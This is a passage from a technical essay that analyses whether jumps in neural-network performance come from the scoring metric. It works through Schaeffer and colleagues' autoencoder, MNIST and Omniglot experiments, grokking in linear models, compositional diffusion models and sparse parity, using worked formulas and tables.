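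Some photographs are probably much harder to reconstruct than others, since a few numbers can describe a plain blue sky but not a tree full of leaves. Suppose that half of the test images are easy, with median errors half as large as in the table, and the other half are hard, with median errors twice as large. The spread within each half is still 0.25, so each half has its own sharp rise, but the combined scores of the four networks climb steadily, from 0 to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that combining easy and hard examples can also do the opposite. If performance gets worse on the easy examples while it improves on the hard ones, the total can look stagnant and then rise suddenly.

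The mean error alone does not determine the score. Two networks can both have a mean squared error of 0.006, yet with a cutoff of 0.004, the one with a narrow spread of errors succeeds on 7% of the images and the one with a wide spread succeeds on 54%. A few very bad reconstructions raise the second network's mean but have little effect on its success rate. Readers therefore cannot calculate Schaeffer and colleagues' cutoff curve from the smooth curve of mean errors they plotted. Readers would also need each network's distribution of errors, which the paper does not report.

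The spread can be estimated by comparing the plotted scores at the two cutoffs. If a network succeeds on 40% of the images at 0.004, the log-normal model predicts success on 8% at 0.003 when s is 0.25, and on 29% when s is 1. A wide gap between the two curves at the same network size indicates a narrow spread.

### Measuring the sharpness

For the autoencoders, Schaeffer and colleagues report no numerical measure of sharpness. They did use one in their analysis of BIG-Bench, taken from the benchmark's creators and called the emergence score. For a rising curve, it is

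emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

where a step is the change in score from one model size to the next. A large total rise combined with mostly small steps gives a high value. A straight line simply gets its number of steps, so a line through eight equally spaced sizes gets 7.

For the log-normal example with eight networks, doubling in size from 10,000 parameters, the formula gives 34 for the narrow spread and 6.6 for the wide one. By this measure, the wide-spread curve is no more emergent than a straight line. The formula needs enough model sizes to work. With only the four networks in the table, it gives 2.0 for the narrow spread and 2.7 for the wide one, wrongly ranking the wide spread as more emergent.

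### The choice of cutoff

Schaeffer and colleagues write that the sharp ability appears "for particular choices of c". In the log-normal model, changing the cutoff moves the curve left or right without changing its shape if the spread is the same for every network. Lowering the cutoff from 0.004 to 0.003 means a network needs 1.8 times as many parameters to reach the same score.

The cutoff determines which part of the curve falls inside the observed range. With the narrow spread and a cutoff of 0.03, the smallest network in the table succeeds on 95% of the images, so the plot is nearly flat at the top. With a cutoff of 0.015, the score jumps from 12% to 99% between the first two networks, then levels off. With a cutoff of 0.001, even the largest network succeeds on only 0.3%, so the whole family looks incapable. A long flat stretch followed by a late rise requires a cutoff near the error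 of the best networks. With the wide spread, no cutoff produces a sharp rise.

A single cutoff chosen to produce a jump is enough to show that a metric can create one, although choosing it this way would be a serious flaw in a study of how well autoencoders work. The example does not show how often cutoffs chosen for other reasons would also produce a jump.

Published claims about language models involve selection too. Benchmark tasks differ in difficulty, and a jump is visible only if the models start to succeed within the range of sizes tested. Researchers who look through hundreds of tasks will find some where this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would probably look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at about a million, although their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and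 10 families multiply to 88,000.

### Predicting the rise from smaller networks

A jump under a cutoff metric can be predictable from the median errors even when the earlier scores are almost no help. In the narrow-spread column, the two smallest networks score 0 and 0.003, and their median errors are 0.02 and 0.008. The error fell by a factor of 2.5 while the size grew 6.25-fold, so a further 16-fold increase in size should divide the error by four, to 0.002. Putting this value into the formula gives the correct score of 99.7% for the largest network.

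A larger test was enough to reveal the GPT-3 models' early progress in arithmetic, but it would be a poor substitute for the graded error here. In the narrow-spread example, the smallest network would succeed on about one image in 16 billion.

The forecast also depends on the spread staying the same as the networks grow. If the spread widened from 0.25 to 1 at 1 million parameters, the median error would still be 0.002, but the score would be 76% instead of 99.7%. Predicting a cutoff score therefore requires tracking how much the errors vary between images as well as their typical size.

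## Classifying digits and characters with every answer required

Schaeffer and colleagues used the all-or-nothing score for their two experiments on handwritten digits and characters. It is easier to predict than a cutoff score, because predicting a cutoff score requires knowing how much the errors vary between images. If the images in each group are drawn independently at random, the expected all-or-nothing score depends only on the network's ordinary accuracy.

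### LeNet networks on MNIST digits

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, including 10,000 for testing. LeNet is an early convolutional network that slides small filters across an image to detect features such as strokes, then uses these features in its final layers to classify the image as one of the ten digits. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a family of LeNet networks and plotted the results from roughly 10,000 to 100,000 parameters. Ordinary accuracy, the share of test digits a network classifies correctly, rose smoothly in an S-shaped curve that they call "commonplace".

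They then switched to the all-or-nothing score for groups of K images. They report that the same family then shows an "emergent" ability to classify sets of digits.

The text describes group sizes K increasing from 1 to 5, but the plot shows K = 6, 8 and 10. The preprint that Schaeffer and colleagues posted in May 2023 has the same mismatch. Larger groups make the effect look stronger. A network with 80% accuracy would get 33% of groups of five entirely right, but only 11% of groups of ten.

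The appendix describes the experiment in one paragraph. It omits how the researchers varied network size, how long they trained the networks and how many random starting points they used.

Next to their own plot, the researchers placed a published curve for GPT-3 on grounded conceptual mappings. In this task, a language model must learn to apply a concept, such as a compass direction, to a small world described in text. According to Wei and colleagues, only the largest GPT-3 model scored above chance. The caption on the copied curve wrongly attributes the task to BIG-Bench, but it comes from a separate study. The horizontal axis is also mislabeled as parameters. Its values are amounts of training computation and run from 10^21 to 10^23, while the largest GPT-3 model has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters. The axis error hardly affects the comparison of shapes, since Wei and colleagues found that plots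 against computation and against parameters look similar.

### The exact score for independent images

Take one trained network that identifies a share p of all digits correctly. If a researcher draws a digit at random, the network has a probability p of getting it right. If the researcher draws a second digit independently, the probability is p again, whatever happened with the first. The probabilities multiply, so for K digits

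expected all-or-nothing score = p^K

This has the same form as the p^L formula for an answer of several tokens, but here it is exact because the researcher draws the images independently. It requires no assumption about how the network makes mistakes.

Differences in difficulty between images do not matter either. Suppose half of the digits are clear and the network gets them all right, while the other half are messy and it gets 60% right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A random group of five usually contains both kinds, and the expected score is 0.8^5, or 33%. The same mixture of easy and hard cases gave 54% for five-digit sums, because all the digits of a sum share the difficulty of one problem.

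| Ordinary accuracy (p) | All 3 right | All 5 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

As ordinary accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the share of groups of ten with every answer right only reaches 0.11. As accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99, that share climbs to 0.90. A network needs an accuracy of about 0.93 to get half of all groups of ten right.

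Anyone who has the ordinary accuracy curve can therefore calculate the curves for K = 6, 8 and 10 by raising each accuracy value to the power K, without further training or testing. If ordinary accuracy follows a logistic curve, scoring in groups of ten makes its steepest part about 40% steeper and otherwise mainly delays the rise.

Calculating the score this way is also more precise than counting the groups a network gets entirely right. The 10,000 test images make 1,000 separate groups of ten. A network with 50% accuracy would get about one group right on average, and more than a third of the time it would get none right and appear unable to do the task at all. Its ordinary accuracy is measured on all 10,000 images, so raising it to the tenth power gives an estimate of 0.001 with a standard error of about 10% of its value, compared with about 100% for counting groups.

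A researcher who never repeats an image within a group will get a score slightly lower than p^K, because the test set is finite. With 10,000 images and groups of ten, the difference is less than 0.0002.

Averaging over several networks of the same size can cause a larger discrepancy. If two networks have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.8, which gives a score of 0.11 for groups of ten. The networks' actual scores are 0.03 and 0.35, which average 0.19. Raising each network's accuracy to the power K before averaging avoids this discrepancy.

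Schaeffer and colleagues write that the ability looks emergent "especially when combined with sparse sampling of model sizes". If they had trained only three networks, with ordinary accuracies of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.99, the scores for groups of ten would be 0.001, 0.03 and 0.90. Those scores stay nearly flat and then jump, although ordinary accuracy rises at each step. Testing few model sizes and scoring large groups together make the change look sharper than either would alone, so a plot that combines them does not show how much of the apparent sharpness comes from the metric.

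Some practical tasks require every digit to be right. A machine's reading of a ten-digit account number is useless if one digit is wrong. But one person usually writes the whole number, so an untidy writer could cause several errors in the same number. The machine's score would then probably be higher than p^10.

### Transformers on Omniglot characters

Schaeffer and colleagues' second classification experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 examples of each. They based the set-up on *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), a study of in-context learning, in which a model learns something new from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Chan and colleagues call this ability emergent because nobody designed the model or its training objective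 to produce it. Emergence in this sense does not imply a sudden rise at some model size.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, each input is a sequence of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, called the query, whose label the model must predict. A small convolutional network converts each image into a list of numbers that the Transformer can process, and a lookup table does the same for each label. The Transformer is causal, or decoder-only, which means that at each position it can use only that item and earlier ones. The training loss counts only the prediction for the query. The standard model has 12 layers and 831,479 parameters, which is close to the 1 million mark on the axis of Schaeffer and colleagues' plot.

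Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either store the label in its weights or find an earlier image of the same character in the sequence and copy its label. Chan and colleagues encouraged copying with "bursty" sequences, in which the query character appeared three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model could not succeed just by choosing the most common label.

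They also tested the two ways of answering separately. To test copying, they showed the model four examples each of two unfamiliar characters and assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters at random. They compared only the model's outputs for those two labels, so chance was 50%. To test memory, they asked about a familiar character that did not appear earlier in the sequence, and the model usually had to choose among about 1,600 labels.

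Schaeffer and colleagues trained Transformers to classify the images in a sequence autoregressively, one after another, and applied the all-or-nothing score to sequences of L images. Here too, the text gives sequence lengths from 1 to 5, but the plot shows only 1 and 3. Accuracy on single images increases with model size, and for three images the researchers report a "seemingly emergent" ability.

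With only three images per sequence, a network with 80% accuracy on each image gets about half of all sequences right if p^L holds, so the delay is much shorter than in the MNIST plot. The number of possible labels also affects where the curve starts. Guessing among 1,600 labels is right less than 0.1% of the time, so even the single-image curve can start near zero. With two labels, guessing would be right 50% of the time for one image and 12.5% for three. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report how many characters they used.

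### Correlated errors within a sequence

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the MNIST images in a group as independent, but do not say this of the Omniglot sequences. Errors in a sequence might be correlated for several reasons. If a character appears three times and the network has not learned it, the network may well get all three images wrong. If the network is given the correct label after each image, it can copy that label when the character returns, which makes sequences with repeated characters easier than others. If it is given its own earlier answers instead, one mistake can cause others on later images. The paper does not specify whether characters repeat or which labels the network receives, so it is unclear which of these reasons apply.

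As with tokens, the exact score is the product of the chances of getting each image right, given that the earlier ones were right. If each factor is p, the score for three images is p^3. If a correct answer makes the next one more likely to be correct, the later factors are larger and the score exceeds p^3.

The per-image accuracy still sets an upper and a lower limit on the score. A network cannot get all the images right more often than it gets any one of them right, so when every position has accuracy p, the score is at most p. The chance of at least one mistake is at most L(1 − p), the sum of the chances of a mistake on each image, so the score is at least 1 − L(1 − p). *Multi-label classification* (2020) uses the lower limit for networks that assign several labels to one input, bounding the all-or-nothing error by the error per label times the number of labels, regardless of how the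 errors are correlated.

A simple model helps to show what happens between these limits. Suppose that in a fraction r of sequences the network gets either every image right or every image wrong, with probabilities p and 1 − p. In the rest, its errors are independent. The score is then

rp + (1 − r)p^L

and r is also the correlation between the results on any two images in a sequence. For three images, the formula gives the following scores.

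| Accuracy per image (p) | Lowest possible | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) | Highest possible (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For accurate networks, the score with independent errors is already close to the lowest possible, so correlation between errors may raise it but can hardly lower it. The increase matters most for weak networks. A correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the score of a network with 50% accuracy, but adds less than one percentage point at 99%. A correlation that is similar at every model size therefore lifts the low part of the curve and makes the rise look less abrupt. With complete correlation, the three-image curve is identical to the single-image curve.

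The correlation could also change with model size. If errors were more correlated in larger networks, the all-or-nothing score would rise faster than p^3 predicts. Part of that rise would come from a real change in the pattern of mistakes, which average accuracy does not measure.

Such a change is plausible because networks in this set-up can switch between copying labels from the context and recalling them from training. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning tended to decline during training as memory of the trained characters improved. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also reports that in-context learning appeared and later faded in a modified version of the Omniglot experiment. Both results describe changes during training, and neither establishes that the same shift occurs between small and large models.

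Differences in accuracy between positions have the opposite effect, lowering the score for a given average accuracy. The first image in a sequence has no labelled examples before it, while later images may benefit from them. Suppose that accuracy is 60% on the first image and 90% on each of the next two, with independent errors. The average is 80%, but the score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 49%, slightly below the 51% it would be if accuracy were 80% on all three.

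For the same reason, the single-image curve may not give the right value of p for longer sequences. If Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on single-image sequences, the networks had no earlier labels to copy and had to rely on memory. A better test of p^3 would be to record accuracy at each position in the three-image sequences, multiply the three values, and compare the product with the all-or-nothing score. The difference would measure the effect of correlated errors.

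### The control metric

In both classification experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues use ordinary accuracy as the control and label its curve "No Emergent Ability". But ordinary accuracy scores each answer as 0 or 1, just like multiple-choice grade, which they call discontinuous.

Both classification experiments compare two hard metrics, and neither includes a soft metric such as cross-entropy. Ordinary accuracy rises smoothly while the all-or-nothing score looks emergent, so discontinuity alone cannot cause the apparent emergence. The all-or-nothing score differs in giving no partial credit for a group. A network that gets nine of ten digits right scores 0.9 under ordinary accuracy and 0 under the all-or-nothing score.

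Research on multi-label classification makes the same distinction with two standard measures. Hamming loss is the share of individual labels that are wrong, while subset 0/1 loss counts the whole set as wrong if it contains any mistake. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) describes both as generalisations of the 0/1 loss for a single label, so they are identical when there is only one label. If each of ten labels is correct with probability p, the expected Hamming loss is still 1 − p, but the expected subset loss for independent images is 1 − p^10.

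Ordinary accuracy rises smoothly because different images cross the threshold at different network sizes, just as a wide spread of errors smooths a cutoff score. In Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematical model, by contrast, multiple-choice grade jumps because a network of a given size has the same probability of a correct answer on every question, so with two options all the questions cross 50% together. An analogy on Windows on Theory has the same feature. An athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. With hurdles of many heights, the number cleared would rise gradually, even though each hurdle would still be pass or fail.

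Descriptions of the debate often overlook this difference. Wei classes both multiple-choice accuracy and exact match as "hard" metrics. March 2026 slides from a Stanford reading group on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper summarise its main argument as being that emergent abilities result from discontinuous metrics. The MNIST and Omniglot controls are counterexamples to that claim as a general rule.

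The controls also weaken Schaeffer and colleagues' reply to Wei and colleagues about jumps on classification tasks. A step-function metric such as multiple-choice grade makes the average score jump only if many questions cross the threshold at nearly the same model size, which did not happen with the digits and characters.

The researchers matched the Omniglot result to GPT-3's published scores on MMLU, and the MNIST result to its scores on grounded conceptual mappings. Wei and colleagues list both benchmarks as examples of classification tasks. An MMLU question requires one choice among four options, so its score corresponds to the single-image control, not to the curve for three correct answers in a row. Requiring several correct answers can reproduce the shape of the MMLU curve, but MMLU has no such requirement, so its rise must have another source, such as questions that become answerable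 at similar model sizes or the small number of large models in the plot.

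## Other toy systems in which the scoring rule accounts for the jump

Two other papers, both from October 2023, describe small non-language systems in which a jump depends on how researchers score the outputs. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) analyses linear models, and *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to draw coloured shapes. Both support the general claim that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they follow models through training and do not directly address jumps across model sizes.

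### A linear model that generalises late

Levi and colleagues used a teacher-student problem. The teacher is a fixed linear function that multiplies each input number by a random weight and adds up the results. The student has the same form but starts with different random weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the student's weights in small steps until its outputs match the teacher's on a fixed set of training examples. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.

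By chance, the training inputs vary more along some directions than along others. Gradient descent quickly corrects the student's errors along directions with a lot of variation and slowly corrects the rest. Let v be the variance of the training inputs along a direction, η the learning rate (the size of each training step) and t the number of steps. For a model with one output and many inputs, the losses are approximately

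training loss = average of v × e^(−4ηvt)

test loss = average of e^(−4ηvt)

where both averages run over all directions. The losses are mean squared errors and both start at 1. They differ only in the factor v. A direction along which the training inputs hardly vary adds almost nothing to the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss because new inputs vary equally in all directions. The student also corrects such directions last, so the test loss lags behind the training loss.

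The size of the lag depends mainly on λ, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9, v ranges from about 0.003 to 3.8. When λ is above 1, the training inputs do not vary along some directions, and the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/λ.

To get an accuracy from these losses, Levi and colleagues counted an example as correct when its squared error was below a cutoff c. They took this construction from Liu and colleagues' work on grokking. The student's errors follow a normal distribution whose variance equals the loss, so

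accuracy = erf(√(c/(2 × loss)))

Here erf is the error function, and the formula gives the probability that an error lies between −√c and √c. The paper's derivation has a stray factor of 2, but the final formula is correct. Accuracy is about 25% when the loss is ten times the cutoff, 68% when they are equal, and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the cutoff.

One of the cases in the paper has 1,000 inputs, λ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and a cutoff of 0.001. The formulas give these approximate values:

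| Training steps | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 250 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 26% | 7% |
| 2,500 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 96% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 100% | 47% |
| 25,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.0002 | 100% | 98% |

Training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps, and test accuracy reaches it after about 22,900. By step 2,500, the test loss has already fallen 98% from its initial value, although test accuracy is still 17%. Someone who saw only the accuracies might wrongly conclude that the student memorised its examples early and learned the rule much later. Levi and colleagues both solved the equations and ran the training, and the measured curves closely matched the predicted ones without any fitted parameters.

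### What the cutoff explains

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". They see no transition from memorisation to understanding or other qualitative change in the student's ability to generalise, and nothing special happens to the loss when it passes the cutoff.

Changing the cutoff supports their reading. With c = 0.1 instead of 0.001, test accuracy would reach 95% after about 2,100 steps. At step 2,500, the same student would have a test accuracy of 97% under the loose cutoff and 17% under the strict one, so the step at which it "generalised" is meaningful only if the cutoff is given.

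The cutoff does not create the lag between the losses, however. At step 2,500 the test loss is about 90 times the training loss, a gap that is visible without converting either to an accuracy. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that such a lag can be arbitrarily long in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their result concerns squared error itself. The training error falls early, while the test error stays above a chosen level long afterwards before it too becomes small. A weaker penalty lengthens the delay. In Levi and colleagues' model, therefore, the apparent moment of discovery is an artifact, but the delay in generalising is real.

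As with the reconstructed images, the one-output model's accuracy rises gradually because the squared errors vary widely between examples. The loss must fall about 171-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%.

In Levi and colleagues' formula for several outputs, the same cutoff can produce a much sharper rise in accuracy. They average each example's squared error over all its outputs, and this average varies less between examples when there are more outputs. With 50 outputs, nearly all the examples cross the cutoff together, so the loss needs to fall only about 1.7-fold to take accuracy from 10% to 90%.

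Adding outputs slows training, which lengthens the delay. In this set-up, it also shortens the delay by lowering the initial loss, so that it starts closer to the cutoff. At λ = 0.9, Levi and colleagues found the longest delay with about 50 outputs. With more than about 1,000 outputs, the initial loss is below a cutoff of 0.001, so there is no late rise in accuracy.

Numerical measures of sharpness can also depend on such choices. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits S-shaped curves to training and test accuracy and uses them to calculate the time and sharpness of the jump. These values depend on the chosen accuracy threshold. In the linear model, a different error cutoff would change the accuracy curve, and therefore the measured time of the jump, without changing the student or its outputs.

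Levi and colleagues extended the analysis to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and to networks with one hidden layer. The formulas also described a small nonlinear network well. They caution that accuracy is an exact function of loss only because their model is so simple. In more general settings, low loss usually accompanies high accuracy but does not determine it.

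Their explanation may not cover every linear model that groks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. It proposes that grokking can occur when both error and model complexity guide the search for solutions. The result for Gaussian inputs also does not establish whether the explanation holds for modular arithmetic, the best-known case of grokking, where the network has to learn a rule that a linear function cannot express.

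### Drawing unseen combinations of shape, colour and size

Okawa and colleagues studied a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Each image in their data is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object on a blank background. The object is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. A three-bit code specifies which combination the model should draw.

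The researchers trained the model on 5,000 images from only four combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. (The paper lists the small circle as blue, but the rest of the design implies it should be red.) The model saw triangles, blue objects and small objects, but never two of these properties together. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

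After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model generated 50 images for each combination. Three simple classifiers, called probes, labelled the shape, colour and size in each image. The probes were 100% accurate on held-out images from the original dataset. Okawa and colleagues combined the three results into an additive score, which gives partial credit for each correct property, and a multiplicative score, which gives full credit only when all three are correct.

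For the small blue triangle, the multiplicative score stayed low and then rose suddenly, while the additive score improved smoothly. Both scores used the same generated images, so only the metric differed. The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from them in one property, and then the small blue triangle. The researchers found a similar pattern after removing part of the network, and the order also held when they added background colour as a fourth property.

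Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to multiplication, as in the p^K formula for groups of digits. They propose that the same effect partly explains emergent abilities in larger generative models, but warn that findings from such a simplified system do not transfer directly.

Their own results suggest that multiplication was not the main source of the jump. By the fourth epoch the model had roughly learned shapes and sizes, but it drew mostly in red, the more common colour in its training data, until about the tenth. It learned to use blue for the easier new combinations around the twentieth epoch and for the small blue triangle around the fortieth. When shape and size are always right, the multiplicative score equals the colour accuracy, so if colour accuracy jumps from 10% to 90%, the score does too.

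The additive score hides this late change. With shape and size accuracy both at 100%, the average of the three accuracies would rise from 70% to 97% as colour accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth progress under the additive score deceptive, which is fair here because a model that draws every triangle in red would still score two thirds.

Colour accuracy is itself a hard metric, since the probe classifies each image as either red or blue. Okawa and colleagues do not report a graded colour score, such as how close the object's average colour is to the blue it should have. Without such a score, we can't tell whether the model's images changed abruptly from red to blue or shifted through purple until they crossed the probe's boundary.

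### Learning several abilities at once

Okawa and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of the multiplicative effect. Suppose a task requires n separate abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of acquiring any one that it still lacks. Abilities are independent, and the model never loses one. The probability that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

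They write that the rise becomes much sharper as n increases. The formula supports this only on a logarithmic time axis. With p = 0.05, the probability of having a single ability rises from 10% to 90% between about steps 2 and 45. For three abilities, the same rise takes about 53 steps instead of 43, from about step 12 to step 66.

The later start makes the rise look steeper on a logarithmic axis, because the number of steps grows about 22-fold during the rise for one ability but only 5.4-fold for three. Requiring more abilities also makes the curve S-shaped, with a flat start, instead of climbing from the first step. On a linear time axis, however, the maximum slope falls as the number of required abilities increases.

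In this model, the delay grows only with the logarithm of n when n is large. Doubling the number of required abilities adds about 14 steps if p is 0.05. A model that keeps acquiring separate abilities could therefore become capable of many combinations quickly. Okawa and colleagues call this an explosion of capabilities. It results from the number of possible combinations, and it could occur even if success on each combination rose no faster than success on its parts.

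### Products that the task requires

In Schaeffer and colleagues' digit experiment, the evaluators introduced the product by scoring several digits together. Classifying each digit is a complete task, and nobody needed those particular digits to be read as a group.

The product in the drawing task is harder to dismiss as a choice of metric. Someone who asks for a small blue triangle and gets a small red one didn't get what they wanted. Partial credit can help a developer see that the model is improving, but it doesn't make the picture usable. The same is true of a sum with one wrong digit.

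Okawa and colleagues therefore use the same arithmetic as Schaeffer and colleagues but reach a different conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues see the underlying progress in the smooth score and attribute the jump to the metric, whereas Okawa and colleagues consider the jump the real change in what the model can do and the smooth score misleading. These positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone forecasting when the model will succeed should track the separate properties, while someone deciding whether to use it should look at complete successes.

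Even when a task requires every part to be right, evaluators can multiply probabilities in a way the task does not require. The main text of Okawa and colleagues' paper defines the score as the product of the three probes' probabilities. The appendix instead defines it as the share of images in which all three properties are correct, which, unlike the product, directly counts the images that satisfy the request.

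Multiplying average accuracies can also understate the true rate of complete success when errors tend to occur together, as with the Omniglot sequences.

This problem also affects the researchers' additional test on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. They multiplied the average accuracies for three properties: gender, smiling and hair colour. The classifiers that judged these properties were 96%, 86% and 95% accurate on real photographs, so a model that always produced the right face would score only 78%. The order of learning partly matched the first experiment, with one exception that the researchers attribute to the imbalance between men and women in the data. They do not report an additive score for the faces, so this test does not repeat the comparison of metrics.

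### Later demonstrations

Few later studies outside language appear to have changed only the metric while keeping a model's outputs fixed. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) gives the clearest recent example, a mathematically constructed family of models whose classification accuracy can rise from 0% to 100% in an arbitrarily short time while squared error barely changes.

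Each test input z is a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the model must say whether it is positive or negative. The model outputs a score and predicts the class from its sign. During training the score is

score = z(1 − 2e^(−st)) + ¼e^(−ft)

where t is training time, s is the rate of a slow part of the learning process and f is the rate of a fast part. At the start, the expression in brackets is −1 and every prediction is wrong. It reaches zero when t = ln(2)/s and then becomes positive. By then the fast term has almost vanished if f is much larger than s, so the predictions for all inputs change from wrong to right at nearly the same time.

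With s = 0.1 and f = 1, accuracy is 0% until time 6.85 and 100% from time 7.01. Amir measures squared error against a target score of z, with a conventional factor of one half. This error starts at 4.70 and falls from about 1.19 to 1.15 between those two times. When accuracy reaches 100%, the classifier's scores are still close to zero and far from their targets. Squared error changes smoothly here, but it would be impossible to tell from it alone that the classifications were changing in an important way.

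The example also shows that ordinary accuracy does not always rise gradually. It did for the handwritten digits because different images became classifiable at different network sizes, but in Amir's model it jumps because all the inputs cross the boundary together. A forecaster who knew the slow rate s could calculate in advance when the jump would occur.

Amir presents this as proof that such models exist and does not claim that neural networks normally organise their outputs this way. The starting accuracy of 0% is artificial, since random guessing would get half the answers right. The long delay after the training data are fitted also depends on the theorem's tolerance, which is loose enough for the data to count as fitted while the slow part of the training target is still unlearned. Under a stricter tolerance, fitting the data would also require learning the slow part, and the delay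 could shrink or disappear.

Time-series research has come close to such a comparison without making one. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) studies models that forecast sequences of measurements. It includes some examples in which forecasts on unfamiliar data stay poor until the model reaches a critical size, then improve considerably. It also reports that five metrics, compared on a group of datasets, all fall roughly as power laws with scale. All five are soft metrics, such as percentage error, so the comparison cannot show whether a hard metric would create a jump. A simple test would be to score the same forecasts with both a graded error and a pass-or-fail cutoff.

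## Toy systems in which the jump survives a graded score

In the image networks and the drawing task, a more lenient score improved steadily where the stricter score jumped. But on some equally artificial tasks, the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls steeply, so replacing accuracy with a graded score does not remove the jump. Most of this evidence comes from following one model through training. Two studies also compare models of different sizes, one on many parity problems learned together and the other on addition across many random seeds.

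### Sparse parity

The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. In a sparse parity problem, only a few bits in a longer string matter, and the network must learn from examples which bits these are. Suppose the strings have five bits and the first, third and fourth matter. The string 10110 has three ones in those positions, so the answer is "odd". Changing the second bit doesn't affect the answer, but changing the third makes it "even".

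Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. If a network uses the first and third bits but not the fourth, its answer is right exactly half the time, because the fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A soft metric doesn't improve either, because the best prediction from two of the three bits is a probability of 0.5 for each answer. This gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as the best prediction from none of the bits.

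In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 network designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Every design could solve every combination within 100,000 training steps, although not in every trial. Plotted against training time, error and loss in almost all the designs both stayed near their starting values for a long time and then fell rapidly. Each step used new random strings, so the delay was not due to memorising a fixed training set.

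Two wide networks with polynomial units had no plateau. Their error started to fall immediately and in a roughly straight line, so the jump depends on the network as well as the task.

Barak and colleagues looked for progress during the plateau by measuring how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew gradually while loss and error were flat. Quantities that behave this way are called progress measures. The distance also distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on noise.

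In a million trials, no run succeeded almost immediately. Some would have if training searched blindly until it happened to find the right bits.

### Why a graded score stays flat on parity

Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that explains the plateau. It divides the string into k groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of the bits in each group, and multiplies the k sums. The bits have values of +1 and −1, so the correct answer is the product of the relevant bits.

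Take k = 3 and let every weight start at 1. Training on the average over all strings leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. Each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, which gives

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

where t is training time in suitable units. If each group also has 100 irrelevant bits, the smallest squared error the network can reach by rescaling its output is

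squared error = 1 − (w²/(w² + 100))³

The table gives this error and the approximate accuracy.

| Training time (t) | Relevant weight (w) | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% | 0.997 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% | 0.03 |

By t = 0.75 the relevant weights have quadrupled, but the squared error has fallen by only 0.3%. This is because the network multiplies three signals that start out weak, and the product stays close to zero until all three are fairly strong. The multiplication is part of the task. Unlike a group of digits, a parity problem has only one output, so there are no separate answers to score.

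Barak and colleagues prove a more general result for such networks. With three or more relevant bits and large groups, the error stays at 49% or higher for almost all of the time before the network succeeds.

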